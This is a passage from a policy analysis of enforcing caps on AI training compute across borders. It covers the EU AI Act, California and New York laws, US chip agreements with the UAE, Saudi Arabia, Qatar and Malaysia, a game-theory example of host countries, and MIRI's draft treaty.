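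The EU has tried to limit this escape. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for a model that a company builds into its own AI system. The exemption applies only if the company uses the model solely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, the use doesn't affect people's rights, and the model doesn't pose systemic risk. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would normally fail the last condition.

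But an American developer could argue that the Act doesn't apply if it uses the model only in California and Abu Dhabi. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use only if that use is in the EU. The Commission might reply that the Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, for example if the model wrote part of a product for European customers. Pistillo considers the Act's treatment of internal use an open question.

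The developer might also claim the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, as covering only systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and excluding research aimed at a product. On that reading, a developer could hardly claim the exemption for a model that was helping to build its next commercial model.

A market rule could also fail if the developer sold a product derived from the forbidden model. The developer might train a smaller model on the large one's answers, or let another company modify the large one and sell it under a new name. In the EU, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. A sales ban to enforce a cap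 would need to cover modified versions no matter who made them. Smaller models trained on the large one's answers would be harder to cover, because a buyer or regulator might not be able to tell where the training data came from.

### California and New York

California's frontier-developer law, Senate Bill 53, deals with internal use more directly than the EU Act, requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Neither definition depends on where training takes place. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

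New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, differs slightly on location. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 covered frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It would therefore have covered a frontier model trained in the state, as well as one trained in Abu Dhabi and offered to New Yorkers. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

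Neither state limits the size of a training run, so a developer gains little under these laws by training abroad. It would still have much the same duties as long as it did business in the two states. The laws' penalties are also far too small to enforce a cap, because a developer that expected to earn billions from a larger model would treat a few million dollars in fines as a minor expense.

### A training run through a UAE subsidiary

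Suppose the United States caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations. An American developer sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in the UAE, and the subsidiary rents 100,000 GB300 chips from an Emirati-owned cloud for 90 days. Engineers control the run from San Francisco. The run reaches 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, as in the earlier example with these chips.

If the cap binds only American cloud companies, the run is legal. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. That rule could have exposed the subsidiary if it rented from an American cloud company, but not if it rented from an Emirati one.

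The other rules would produce different results.

| US rule | Result | What the government must prove | What it can enforce at home | The developer's likely next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on American clouds only | The run is legal | Nothing, because no American cloud is involved | Nothing | Train the next model the same way |
| Cap on corporate groups | The parent has broken the law | Control of the subsidiary, and a run above the limit | Fines on the parent and an order to stop | Take a minority stake or move its headquarters |
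| Ban on help by US persons | The engineers and parent have broken the law | That each of them knowingly helped | Fines and prison | Use foreign staff outside the United States |
| Ban on selling the model | The run is legal, but American sales are not | That this model's training exceeded the cap | Fines on sellers and orders to stop sales | Use the model internally or sell it abroad |

If the developer's worldwide revenue were $50 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion. That is less than the $2.2 billion it would pay to rent the chips, so it might accept the fine as a cost of training. If half of its revenue came from American customers, a sales ban would put up to $25 billion a year at risk. The actual loss would be smaller because the developer could keep selling older models, but it would grow as competitors released better ones.

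A corporate-group rule and a sales ban would work better together. The group rule would cover the subsidiary even if the model stayed inside the company, and the sales ban would reduce the benefit of moving the headquarters. A duty on persons would help most if the developer used a minority stake or spin-off but still depended on American researchers.

### Objections and replies

A company may face contradictory orders from its home and host governments. In 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered Dresser's French subsidiary to deliver its compressors anyway, and it did. The United States penalized the subsidiary but lifted the pipeline sanctions that November.

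A training cap would usually cause a milder conflict, because a country that permits large training runs doesn't normally require them. The UAE subsidiary could obey both governments by stopping the run. However, a contract with an Emirati state fund could lead the UAE to order the subsidiary to continue. The developer could then use the order as an excuse for exceeding the cap, so the American law should forbid the developer to sign a contract that makes an unapproved run compulsory.

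Governments can also disagree about access to a model. Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed US government permission to share its Mythos model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that White House restrictions further complicated the talks. The EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed giving it access, but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The talks began before the Commission could compel access. Even so, a market regulator might have to decide whether to allow sales of a model that another government won't let it examine. It could refuse until it had seen enough evidence.

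The size of a foreign training run may also be difficult to prove. Testing a finished model shows what it can do but gives only a rough idea of how much computation went into it. Companies don't always report what they should, either. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a testing incident in May.

A rough estimate would be enough for a run far above the limit. If investigators knew the size of the UAE run only to within a factor of three, their lowest estimate would still be 2.6 × 10²⁶. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ could more easily escape. A market rule could reduce this uncertainty by making the seller prove compliance with cloud bills and training records that an independent auditor could check. A developer could forge these records, but many engineers would know, and any of them could report it.

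Checking the records also requires people. The EU's AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few. Christoph cites a recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. A regulator that only had to check a few training runs above 10²⁶ operations could be smaller, but it would need experts who could recognize a false training record.

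Strict rules might also make developers leave. Access to the American market gives them a strong reason to stay, and a sales ban would still apply if they left. The ban would be much weaker if most of a developer's customers were abroad or if the model was more valuable inside the company than on the market. If a developer left, the state could lose authority over the company's later research as well as the one training run, and perhaps lose much of the company's talent.

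Other governments may retaliate against a market rule that mainly affects their companies. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price", according to Soares' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). An EU ban on models above a European cap would mainly affect American developers and could provoke a similar response. A US ban on models that American developers trained in breach of an American cap would give other governments less reason to object. If the ban also covered foreign developers that had never been under the cap, those developers would have to choose between following an American training limit and giving up their American customers.

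## Agreements with the countries that host data centers

The rules described so far would let the United States punish a developer for training in Abu Dhabi or Johor, but only the local government can send someone into the data center to stop the run. The United States already has arrangements with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and has signed a trade agreement with Malaysia. The hosts get chips or lower tariffs, and in return they help keep American technology out of China. None of the terms described below limits the size of a training run. Malaysia's quick acceptance of the November 2026 chip rule suggests that a host might enforce such a limit if refusing would endanger its chip supply, but it would then have to turn away American developers, the customers it most wants.

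### What a host can do

A host government can send in inspectors, make the operator hand over its records, cut off the electricity and prosecute anyone who refuses to cooperate. A foreign regulator needs the host's help to do any of this, as the FBI did when Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's subsidiary.

Inspectors can count the chips and see how the cables connect them, so they can tell one large cluster from several small ones. Satellite pictures can't show this. Leases and usage logs are even more useful, because they show who had the chips and for how long. Most Malaysian operators have promised their customers confidentiality, which a Malaysian law could override but a request from Washington could not.

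Cutting the power stops a training run at once, but developers save copies of the model during training. They could resume from the last copy when the power came back, or take it to another country. To end the run for good, the host country would have to seize the copies or keep the developer from using any other large cluster.

The host country would also have to put the agreed limit on training runs into its own law. If large training runs are legal in the UAE, an Emirati prosecutor can't easily charge an operator for hosting one, even if the government has promised the United States that it would restrict them.

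### What a host wants in return

The UAE wants chips and hopes to sell computing power well beyond its borders. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the country, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In a speech announcing the first chip deliveries, the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the country was "all in on American tech" and had committed $1.4 trillion to investments over the next decade, Khaleej Times reported.

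A host government may also want political influence. In The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the UAE hopes to use its control of computing power much as oil states use oil. A government with that aim would be reluctant to let Washington decide who may train what on its territory. Since the Iranian attacks, the UAE has also had a strong interest in American military protection.

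Malaysia's interest is mainly economic. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was its largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each, according to The Straits Times. Malaysia would like to keep its access to American chips without losing its Chinese customers.

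### The United Arab Emirates

The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, which the Commerce Department called a "framework" between the two governments, dates from President Trump's visit in May 2025. The UAE promised to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the two countries agreed to strengthen know-your-customer checks. The campus's computing power is reserved for the largest American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. This limits who can sell the computing power but not how large a job a customer can run. A joint working group of the two governments first met in April 2026, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

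In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The approval that followed that year was much smaller, letting G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Even so, that many GB300s could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilization, using 16-bit numbers. A quota meant to limit how many chips might leak to China can therefore be far too large to enforce a training cap.

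In July 2026 BIS went further and moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes close American allies. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that advanced chips still need a license unless they go to approved recipients, which include Emirati government agencies and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are approved for 270 days, until April 6, 2027. After that, they must become "U.S. companies" or ask BIS for new approval.

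The exemption for Emirati government agencies excludes state-owned corporations, and G42's approval is temporary. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy therefore overstate the change when they write that the rule removed "all restrictions" on chip sales to the Emirati government and G42, and that state-backed companies can now buy millions of chips. Their other criticism, that the American announcement identified no new security commitments from the UAE, is harder to dismiss. BIS cited the country's existing commitment to prevent diversion, and the bureau has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the Emirati authorities.

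The list of American companies is the bigger problem for a training cap. Several of the eight train frontier models, so the rule lets developers that a cap would restrict get chips in the UAE without a license. BIS wrote the list and could limit it to companies that obey the cap.

The April deadline gives BIS an earlier opportunity to ask G42 to report or refuse very large runs, because BIS will judge any new application case by case and consider the company's record of compliance. If G42 became an American company instead, a cap on American cloud companies might cover it automatically, although the rule doesn't explain what that change would involve. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its present status than to restructure the companies.

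An older agreement, signed when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, binds only the two companies. It contains binding assurances about the secure and responsible use of AI, which the companies developed with both governments. Microsoft could enforce these assurances as a contract or stop working with G42. But it would have a conflict of interest in enforcing a training cap, because it sells computing power in the UAE and develops models itself.

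### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of understanding on AI with the United States in November 2025, six months after the Emirati framework. Humain received approval for as many chips as G42, provided it met security and reporting requirements. But the July 2026 rule did not include Saudi Arabia, so Humain still depends on a license that BIS can revoke for a particular product or user. Park says this access "may be ephemeral". She thinks the UAE did better partly because it has closer defense ties with the United States and because American officials can more easily see how it enforces export controls.

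A revocable license would make a training cap easier to enforce than the UAE's standing approval would. BIS could make a limit on training a condition of each new shipment and withhold the next one if Humain exceeded the limit.

Qatar's quota is much larger. In November 2026 the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centers in Qatar and the rest to QAI, the state's AI company. A cap on American cloud companies could cover the American-owned data centers but would not cover the 100,000 chips for QAI. If those chips are as fast as GB300s, they could carry out the whole 100,000-chip run described earlier.

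Qatar also signed an AI partnership with the US Commerce Department that month. According to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*, the partnership is meant to ease access to technology and increase investment. The Qatari announcement that the article summarizes gives no project locations or timetable, and any inspection terms are unknown.

Qatar and the UAE joined the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. The declaration commits its signatories to protect sensitive AI technology from theft, illicit transfer and hostile acquisition. A developer that trained a very large model on chips it had rented would not be doing any of these things.

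### The trade agreement with Malaysia

The US–Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed on October 26, 2025, is the only one of these arrangements that puts export controls into a detailed trade treaty. Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" (The American Presidency Project, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, 2025). Malaysia must also ensure that its companies don't undermine those controls, and must cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with firms on the American trade blacklist. In return, the United States "may" take this cooperation into account when it applies its own export rules, but it does not promise any chips.

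Article 5.2 would arguably require Malaysia to align with a training cap if BIS adopted the cap as an export control, but it would not apply if Congress imposed the cap on cloud companies through a domestic law. The parties could also dispute whether the words "in force" cover controls that the United States adopted after the signing.

Malaysia reads its duties narrowly. Its trade ministry, MITI, says in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that any implementation of Article 5.2 "remains subject to Malaysian law". The article's statement that Malaysia will act "through its domestic regulatory process" describes how Malaysia is to align its rules, so it would be a weak excuse for not aligning them at all.

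The agreement's main text does not provide for inspections of data centers or for a court or arbitrator to settle disputes. If one side thinks the other has broken the agreement, it can act under its own law, after consultations where practicable. Either side can leave on 180 days' notice.

None of this is in force yet. The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm they have completed their legal procedures. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then declared the agreement "null and void", as Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026) reports. But Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026), and in late November the agreement was still unratified.

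Both governments nevertheless use the agreement in their negotiations. Malaysia insists that its total tariff must not exceed the 19 percent it was promised. The US trade representative has proposed additional tariffs of 18 percent and may raise them to 25 percent if Malaysia's commitments under the agreement prove unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*. Malaysia exported about 233 billion ringgit of goods to the United States in 2025. If a tariff applied to all of them, the difference between 19 and 25 percent would come to about 14 billion ringgit a year. The United States could therefore use tariffs to put pressure on Malaysia over data centers without mentioning chips.

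| Arrangement | Legal form | Chips and users | Inspection | If the host breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE partnership and July 2026 rule | Framework between governments; US regulation | No license for approved recipients | A US export control officer works with the Emirati authorities | BIS can withdraw approvals |
| US–Saudi memorandum and Humain's license | Memorandum of understanding; US license | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Unclear | BIS can revoke the license |
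| US–Qatar partnership and chip approval | Partnership; US export approval | 300,000 chips, up to two-thirds in American-owned data centers | Unknown | BIS can revoke export licenses |
| US–Malaysia trade agreement | Treaty, not yet in force | No quota; Malaysia aligns with US export controls | None in the main text | Tariffs or other action under US law |

### How Malaysia controls American chips

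Malaysia's main export control law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, covers goods on an official list of strategic items. American AI chips were not on the list, so the trade ministry used Section 12, a "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods that someone might misuse. The ministry requires a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through Malaysia, and companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* describes this as a way to close gaps while the government considers adding the chips to the list.

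Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* identifies Malaysia's requirement as Directive No. 1/2025, issued on July 14, 2025, and The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reported it that day. The Straits Times reports that Malaysia's digital minister dated the requirement to July 2026, which is probably a mistake.

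Malaysia's permit requirement for advanced AI chips would do little to enforce a training cap, because it applies when chips leave the country or pass through it, and a developer that rents 100,000 chips in Johor doesn't move any. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the directive is also aimed at chips that may be used in activities related to weapons of mass destruction, so it would be hard to apply to a commercial training run.

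Malaysia's planned disclosure rules would be more useful. Johari said on November 12, 2026 that a law would require data centers to declare, among other things, their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. The ministry also intends to collect information about their customers continually. The rules won't cover chips outside US export controls, so the government could miss a cluster of Chinese chips, although the cluster's electricity use might reveal it.

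Separately, the digital ministry is drafting a data center bill and expects to bring it to parliament in 2027 if the government approves. The bill could be a convenient place to set a limit on training runs.

### Malaysia's response to the November 2026 rule

Malaysian officials learned of the new US chip rule from the news. Johari said they had received nothing from Washington and asked how the rule would apply to computing services. He still told operators to follow American rules or leave the country, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. The government would inform all 117 approved data center projects of the official requirements once it had them.

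A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, also said that Malaysia would comply, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the trade ministry asked Malaysia's investment development authority to tell data centers not to serve them, The Straits Times reports.

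But Malaysia did not accept every American claim. It said that one of the three blacklisted companies the United States had described as Malaysian was not Malaysian. Johari also said he had seen no documents showing that data center tenants had re-exported chips, and would not accuse anyone without them. He wanted the United States to check the buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies were planning to bring in chips. A host country might make the same request under a training cap, since American officials could know more than the host's officials about which developers had been refused at home.

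Compliance may not cost Malaysia much. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the new restrictions could lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, which assumes that data center operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of current construction is postponed. For comparison, the economy grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The damage could be greater if Chinese customers left for good and no one replaced them.

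The November rule also spares the largest American cloud companies, which are among Malaysia's best customers. Analysts at Kenanga expect demand there to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China. A training cap would require Malaysia to refuse some American business, and the developers it turned away would be richer than the average Chinese startup. Malaysia's response to the chip rule is therefore good evidence that it will follow American rules to keep its supply of chips, but weaker evidence that it would enforce a training cap.

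### Data embassies

A host may also agree not to use some of its powers. A data embassy, for example, is a facility on the host's soil that holds another state's data and is under that state's ownership and law. Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data center since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian permission.

Gulf governments have a new reason to want such backups abroad. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones, which the March attacks had damaged. According to EnterpriseAM, no Gulf state has a data embassy yet. Jesse Marks, a consultant it quotes, says it is a lot to ask a country to host sensitive computing that it can't see.

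Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which the country's communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025, would let foreign governments keep data centers in the kingdom under their own law. It would also let commercial cloud providers there store customers' content under the law of an approved foreign state.

Estonia's databases need little computing power, so an arrangement like that doesn't threaten a training cap, but a zone with tens of thousands of AI chips could. If Saudi Arabia gave up its right to enter the zone, it could no longer check the size of a run there, and the run would be legal if the foreign state had no cap. If the zone were under American law, however, an American cap could apply directly on Saudi soil. The host could avoid the problem by keeping the right to count the chips and measure their use in any zone above a certain size, even if it agreed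 never to look at the data.

### What a training agreement would need

The two governments would first need a common threshold and a common way of counting. If Malaysia counted only operations with 16-bit numbers, for example, a developer could use 8-bit numbers to exceed the American limit without breaking the Malaysian one. The governments should also agree on whether to count the computing used for failed runs and for generating synthetic data. The host might readily accept a limit of 10²⁶ operations or higher, since such a limit would affect few of its customers, but it would probably object if the United States could lower the limit later without its consent.

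Operators would then have to report large clusters. About 8,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization can perform 10²⁶ operations within a year, so the reporting threshold should be no higher than 8,000 H100s, or about 4,000 to include 8-bit training. At DayOne Nusajaya's ratio of chips to power, 8,000 H100s draw about 6.5 MW. Malaysia's 117 approved projects average about 200 MW each, and nearly all would be above that level, so electricity records alone would not be enough. But the records would help inspectors find operators that had declared too few chips. Malaysia already plans to collect most of this information and would only have to add Chinese chips, so reporting would be one of the easier terms to accept.

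Inspections are sensitive because the UAE would not want American officials near computers that hold military data, and an American developer would not want Emirati officials near its model weights. Host-country inspectors, accompanied by American observers, could examine chips, cables and usage logs without opening customers' files.

The Malaysian trade agreement, if it takes effect, would allow some checks on training runs. Article 3.4 bars Malaysia from demanding source code or other proprietary knowledge from American companies as a condition of doing business, but a regulator may still demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or inspection. Requiring routine access to every developer's training code would probably violate the article, but regulators should be able to check the size of most runs from usage logs.

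Advance notice of new tenants would give both governments time to find out who was behind a large rental. A 90-day run could be over before an annual report was due, so the operator should notify the host before giving the tenant access to the chips. Malaysia's 30-day notice requirement for chip exports would be a reasonable model. Operators may fear that rivals will learn who their customers are. Royce Tan, the MBSB Research analyst, recommends a secure and confidential reporting system for Malaysia's present rules, and a training agreement would need one too.

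The host also has to refuse runs that the United States has refused. Malaysia's response to the blacklisting of Megaspeed suggests that a host may be willing to do so. But the host gains little from refusing a developer that is prepared to pay well. If a developer offered double the normal rent for the 100,000-chip run described earlier, the data center would earn an extra $2.2 billion in 90 days.

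A threat to stop chip deliveries could outweigh that offer. By the Carnegie researchers' estimates, 1 GW of data centers waiting for chips would lose about $1.8 billion in value over three months and $5.4 billion over a year. A three-month interruption would therefore cost less than the developer's extra rent, but a year without chips would cost more than twice that rent. These estimates are for American sites. The company that loses the chips may also not be the one that earns the rent, but the UAE's government has a stake in both through G42.

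According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS might also penalize countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with new license requirements or a lower export control status for the whole country. The threat would be weaker against a host that already had all the chips it wanted. The United States should therefore approve chips in stages, so that the host still has deliveries to lose if it tolerates evasion.

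If a host could withdraw on 180 days' notice, as in the Malaysian agreement, a developer could book the host's chips when it gave notice and start training six months later, once the cap had lapsed. To prevent this, the cap could continue to apply to all chips delivered while the agreement was in force.

A host may doubt that the United States would carry out its threats. Stopping deliveries to the UAE would also hurt Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, unless BIS exempted them. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that a "lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf makes a complete reversal of American policy hard to imagine. The host might therefore assume that Washington would overlook a violation.

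The United States would also have to show that it was obeying the cap itself. After President Trump's threat to tax companies that build abroad, hosts could easily suspect that a cap was meant to bring their business back to America. They would have more reason to trust the cap if American data centers followed the same reporting and inspection rules. Even then, if Malaysia turned away a developer that could rent the same chips in Indonesia or Thailand, it would lose business and achieve nothing.

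## Caps shared by several states

Capping compute through agreements with individual host countries may only move demand to the next host, and each country that turns a developer away leaves the rest with less competition for the developer's business. A group of states could prevent this without including every possible host. Its members would have to control the chips that outside hosts need, and those hosts would have to value the chips more than the business displaced by the caps.

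### An example with three hosts

Suppose an American cap pushes one training run abroad, and three countries, A, B and C, each have a cluster that could run it. Suppose also that accepting the run is worth $2 billion to a host, and that losing access to new American chips for a year would cost it $5 billion.

Without any threat to their chip supply, all three would take the run. Suppose the United States has agreements with A and B and will cut off chips to either one if it breaks its promise. Accepting the run would leave either one $3 billion worse off, so both refuse. C has made no promise, so it takes the run and earns $2 billion. A and B have turned away business without preventing the run.

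If the threat covers C as well, all three refuse. Each does better by refusing, whatever the others do, so they don't have to trust one another, but they must believe the threat. A host that puts the chance of a cutoff at 30 percent expects to lose $1.5 billion, which is less than the run is worth. Refusing is the better choice only if the chance is above 40 percent.

C might still defect if it already has most of the chips it wants. If a cutoff would cost it only $1 billion, it would come out $1 billion ahead by accepting. The United States could pay C a little more than that to refuse, but it would have to pay again for the next run, and A and B would have reason to exaggerate how tempted they are.

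A new chip supplier would change all three hosts' decisions. If a Chinese company could cover $4 billion of the $5 billion loss, every host would gain by accepting the run. The United States would then have to pay each of them more than $1 billion, or over $3 billion in total, to stop that one run.

| Situation | A's net gain from accepting | B's net gain from accepting | C's net gain from accepting | Result |
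|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | Any of them takes the run |
| Threat to A and B only | −$3 billion | −$3 billion | $2 billion | The run moves to C |
| Threat to all three | −$3 billion | −$3 billion | −$3 billion | All refuse |
| C has a stock of chips | −$3 billion | −$3 billion | $1 billion | The run moves to C |
| C also gets $1.1 billion for refusing | −$3 billion | −$3 billion | −$0.1 billion | All refuse |
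| A new supplier replaces most of the chips | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Any of them takes the run |

The example assumes a fixed gain of $2 billion, but C could charge more once A and B had refused. If the developer paid enough to make the run worth $6 billion to C, even the full $5 billion loss would not deter C. The penalty must therefore exceed the most a developer would pay the last willing host.

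However, one defector may not be able to take every displaced run. If C had room for one 90-day run at a time, it could host only four in the first year and would need more chips to host more.

### The states a cap would need

The supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough that a few governments could cut off most hosts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

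AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market. Phillips-Robins and colleagues name Japan, along with the Netherlands and the United States, as a maker of the most sophisticated manufacturing equipment.

| Role | States | How soon a cutoff would affect an outside host |
|---|---|---|
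| Designing chips | United States | When it next needs chips |
| Making processors | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | When it next needs chips |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | When it next needs chips |
| Supplying manufacturing equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | After years, and only if someone is building a rival chip industry |
| Hosting large clusters | United States, China, Malaysia, and soon the UAE | At once, if the host refuses the run |

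The United States could act alone against many hosts, because its foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips from Taiwan. But Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could make the threat to cut off supplies more credible by adopting the same restrictions in their own law. A host would then have less hope that one supplier would sell to it anyway or that a change of policy in Washington would restore its deliveries.

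Countries that already have large clusters would need to join at the beginning. The Carnegie researchers assume that owners replace their chips every four years, so a host could train on its existing stock long after deliveries stopped. Malaysia is therefore essential, and the UAE will be once Stargate UAE opens. A country with no large cluster could join later, as long as the suppliers withheld chips from it until then.

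### China outside the group

The United States has little left to threaten China with because it already blocks sales of its best chips to China. China also makes its own AI chips, hosts more AI computing than any country except the United States, and has cloud companies that operate abroad.

Few American developers would move a training run to China, because they would have to trust a Chinese operator with their model weights. The greater problems are that Chinese developers could keep training above the limit, and that Chinese chips could replace American ones in a third country.

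According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, China produced only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will produce only 1 to 2 percent as many in 2026. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, is aiming for about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips this year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that even this would fall short of demand. SMIC, which manufactures the chips, lacks ASML's most advanced machines and gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does.

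Whether 750,000 chips could undermine a cap depends on how high the cap is. If a 950PR is about half as fast as an H100, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 65,000 950PRs, or 9 percent of the target. The larger run described earlier, on 100,000 GB300s, would take about 500,000 950PRs, or two-thirds of the target. China could therefore supply a host with enough chips to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ operations, but it could hardly supply enough for a run near today's frontier without leaving its own companies short.

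Those companies are eager to get the chips. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has admitted it can't meet demand.

Chinese chips are also a poor substitute for Nvidia chips in training. DeepSeek wants to use the Inner Mongolia site to run its models, and leading Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia chips for training. An American developer that switched to Huawei chips would have to adapt its training code to Huawei's software, and any problems could use up weeks of a 90-day run.

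These limits may not last. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its most advanced production fivefold over two years. Huawei plans a new generation of chips every year, each about twice as powerful as the last, and says it will soon be able to connect 100,000 chips in one cluster. It also says that customers have installed more than 1,000 of its older "super-nodes", which link many chips into one machine (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). The claims about Huawei are the company's own, but it has brought forward the launch of its next chip, which at least suggests that its schedule is realistic.

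There is much less evidence about Chinese clouds abroad, and no reliable public count of the AI chips they operate there. A 2024 survey by Richardson and colleagues recorded almost no Chinese-run AI investment. Huawei has since explored selling AI chips in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times, which does not report any large sale. Only a Chinese cloud running on Chinese chips would give a host a way around an American cutoff.

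US lawmakers are considering something like the side payments in the example. A Senate bill from May 2026 would create a $500 million fund to help allied governments buy American technology instead of Chinese, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026). The bill covers technologies from AI chips to biotechnology, and even the full $500 million would pay for less than a tenth of one 100,000-chip site. The fund might win over a small country choosing its first cloud provider, but not a host that could earn billions from displaced training.

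### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition that would keep most AI computing in democratic countries. It would be a loose network, not a treaty organization, and it would not limit the total amount of computing. Members would speed up construction and coordinate investment, and they might get better access to American chips than non-members.

The proposal is useful for a cap mainly because its members, the United States and its allies, have most of the supply chain. They could reward enforcement of a limit on training runs with preferential access to chips. But the Carnegie researchers also want more data centers built in member countries. If only American clouds enforced a cap, new sites in Finland or India would give developers more places to avoid it. The coalition would have to agree on a cap before its members built much more, or at least make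 their chip supply conditional on accepting one later.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's much stricter proposal, drafted by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²², to prevent anyone from building an AI that could destroy humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, in which each could veto any decision.

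Members would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The international body would keep a register of the chips and inspect the sites continuously, and any transfer would need its approval. A large data center could stay where it was, under private ownership. To prevent disputes about numerical precision, the draft counts either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

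Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could still rent chips in member countries, but inspectors would monitor how those chips were used. In a November 2025 post, MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-member states. If a country, member or not, continued working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centers.

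The draft also handles a host's withdrawal better than the Malaysian trade agreement does. A departing member would have 12 months to help disable its large clusters, so it could not rent them to a developer afterwards.

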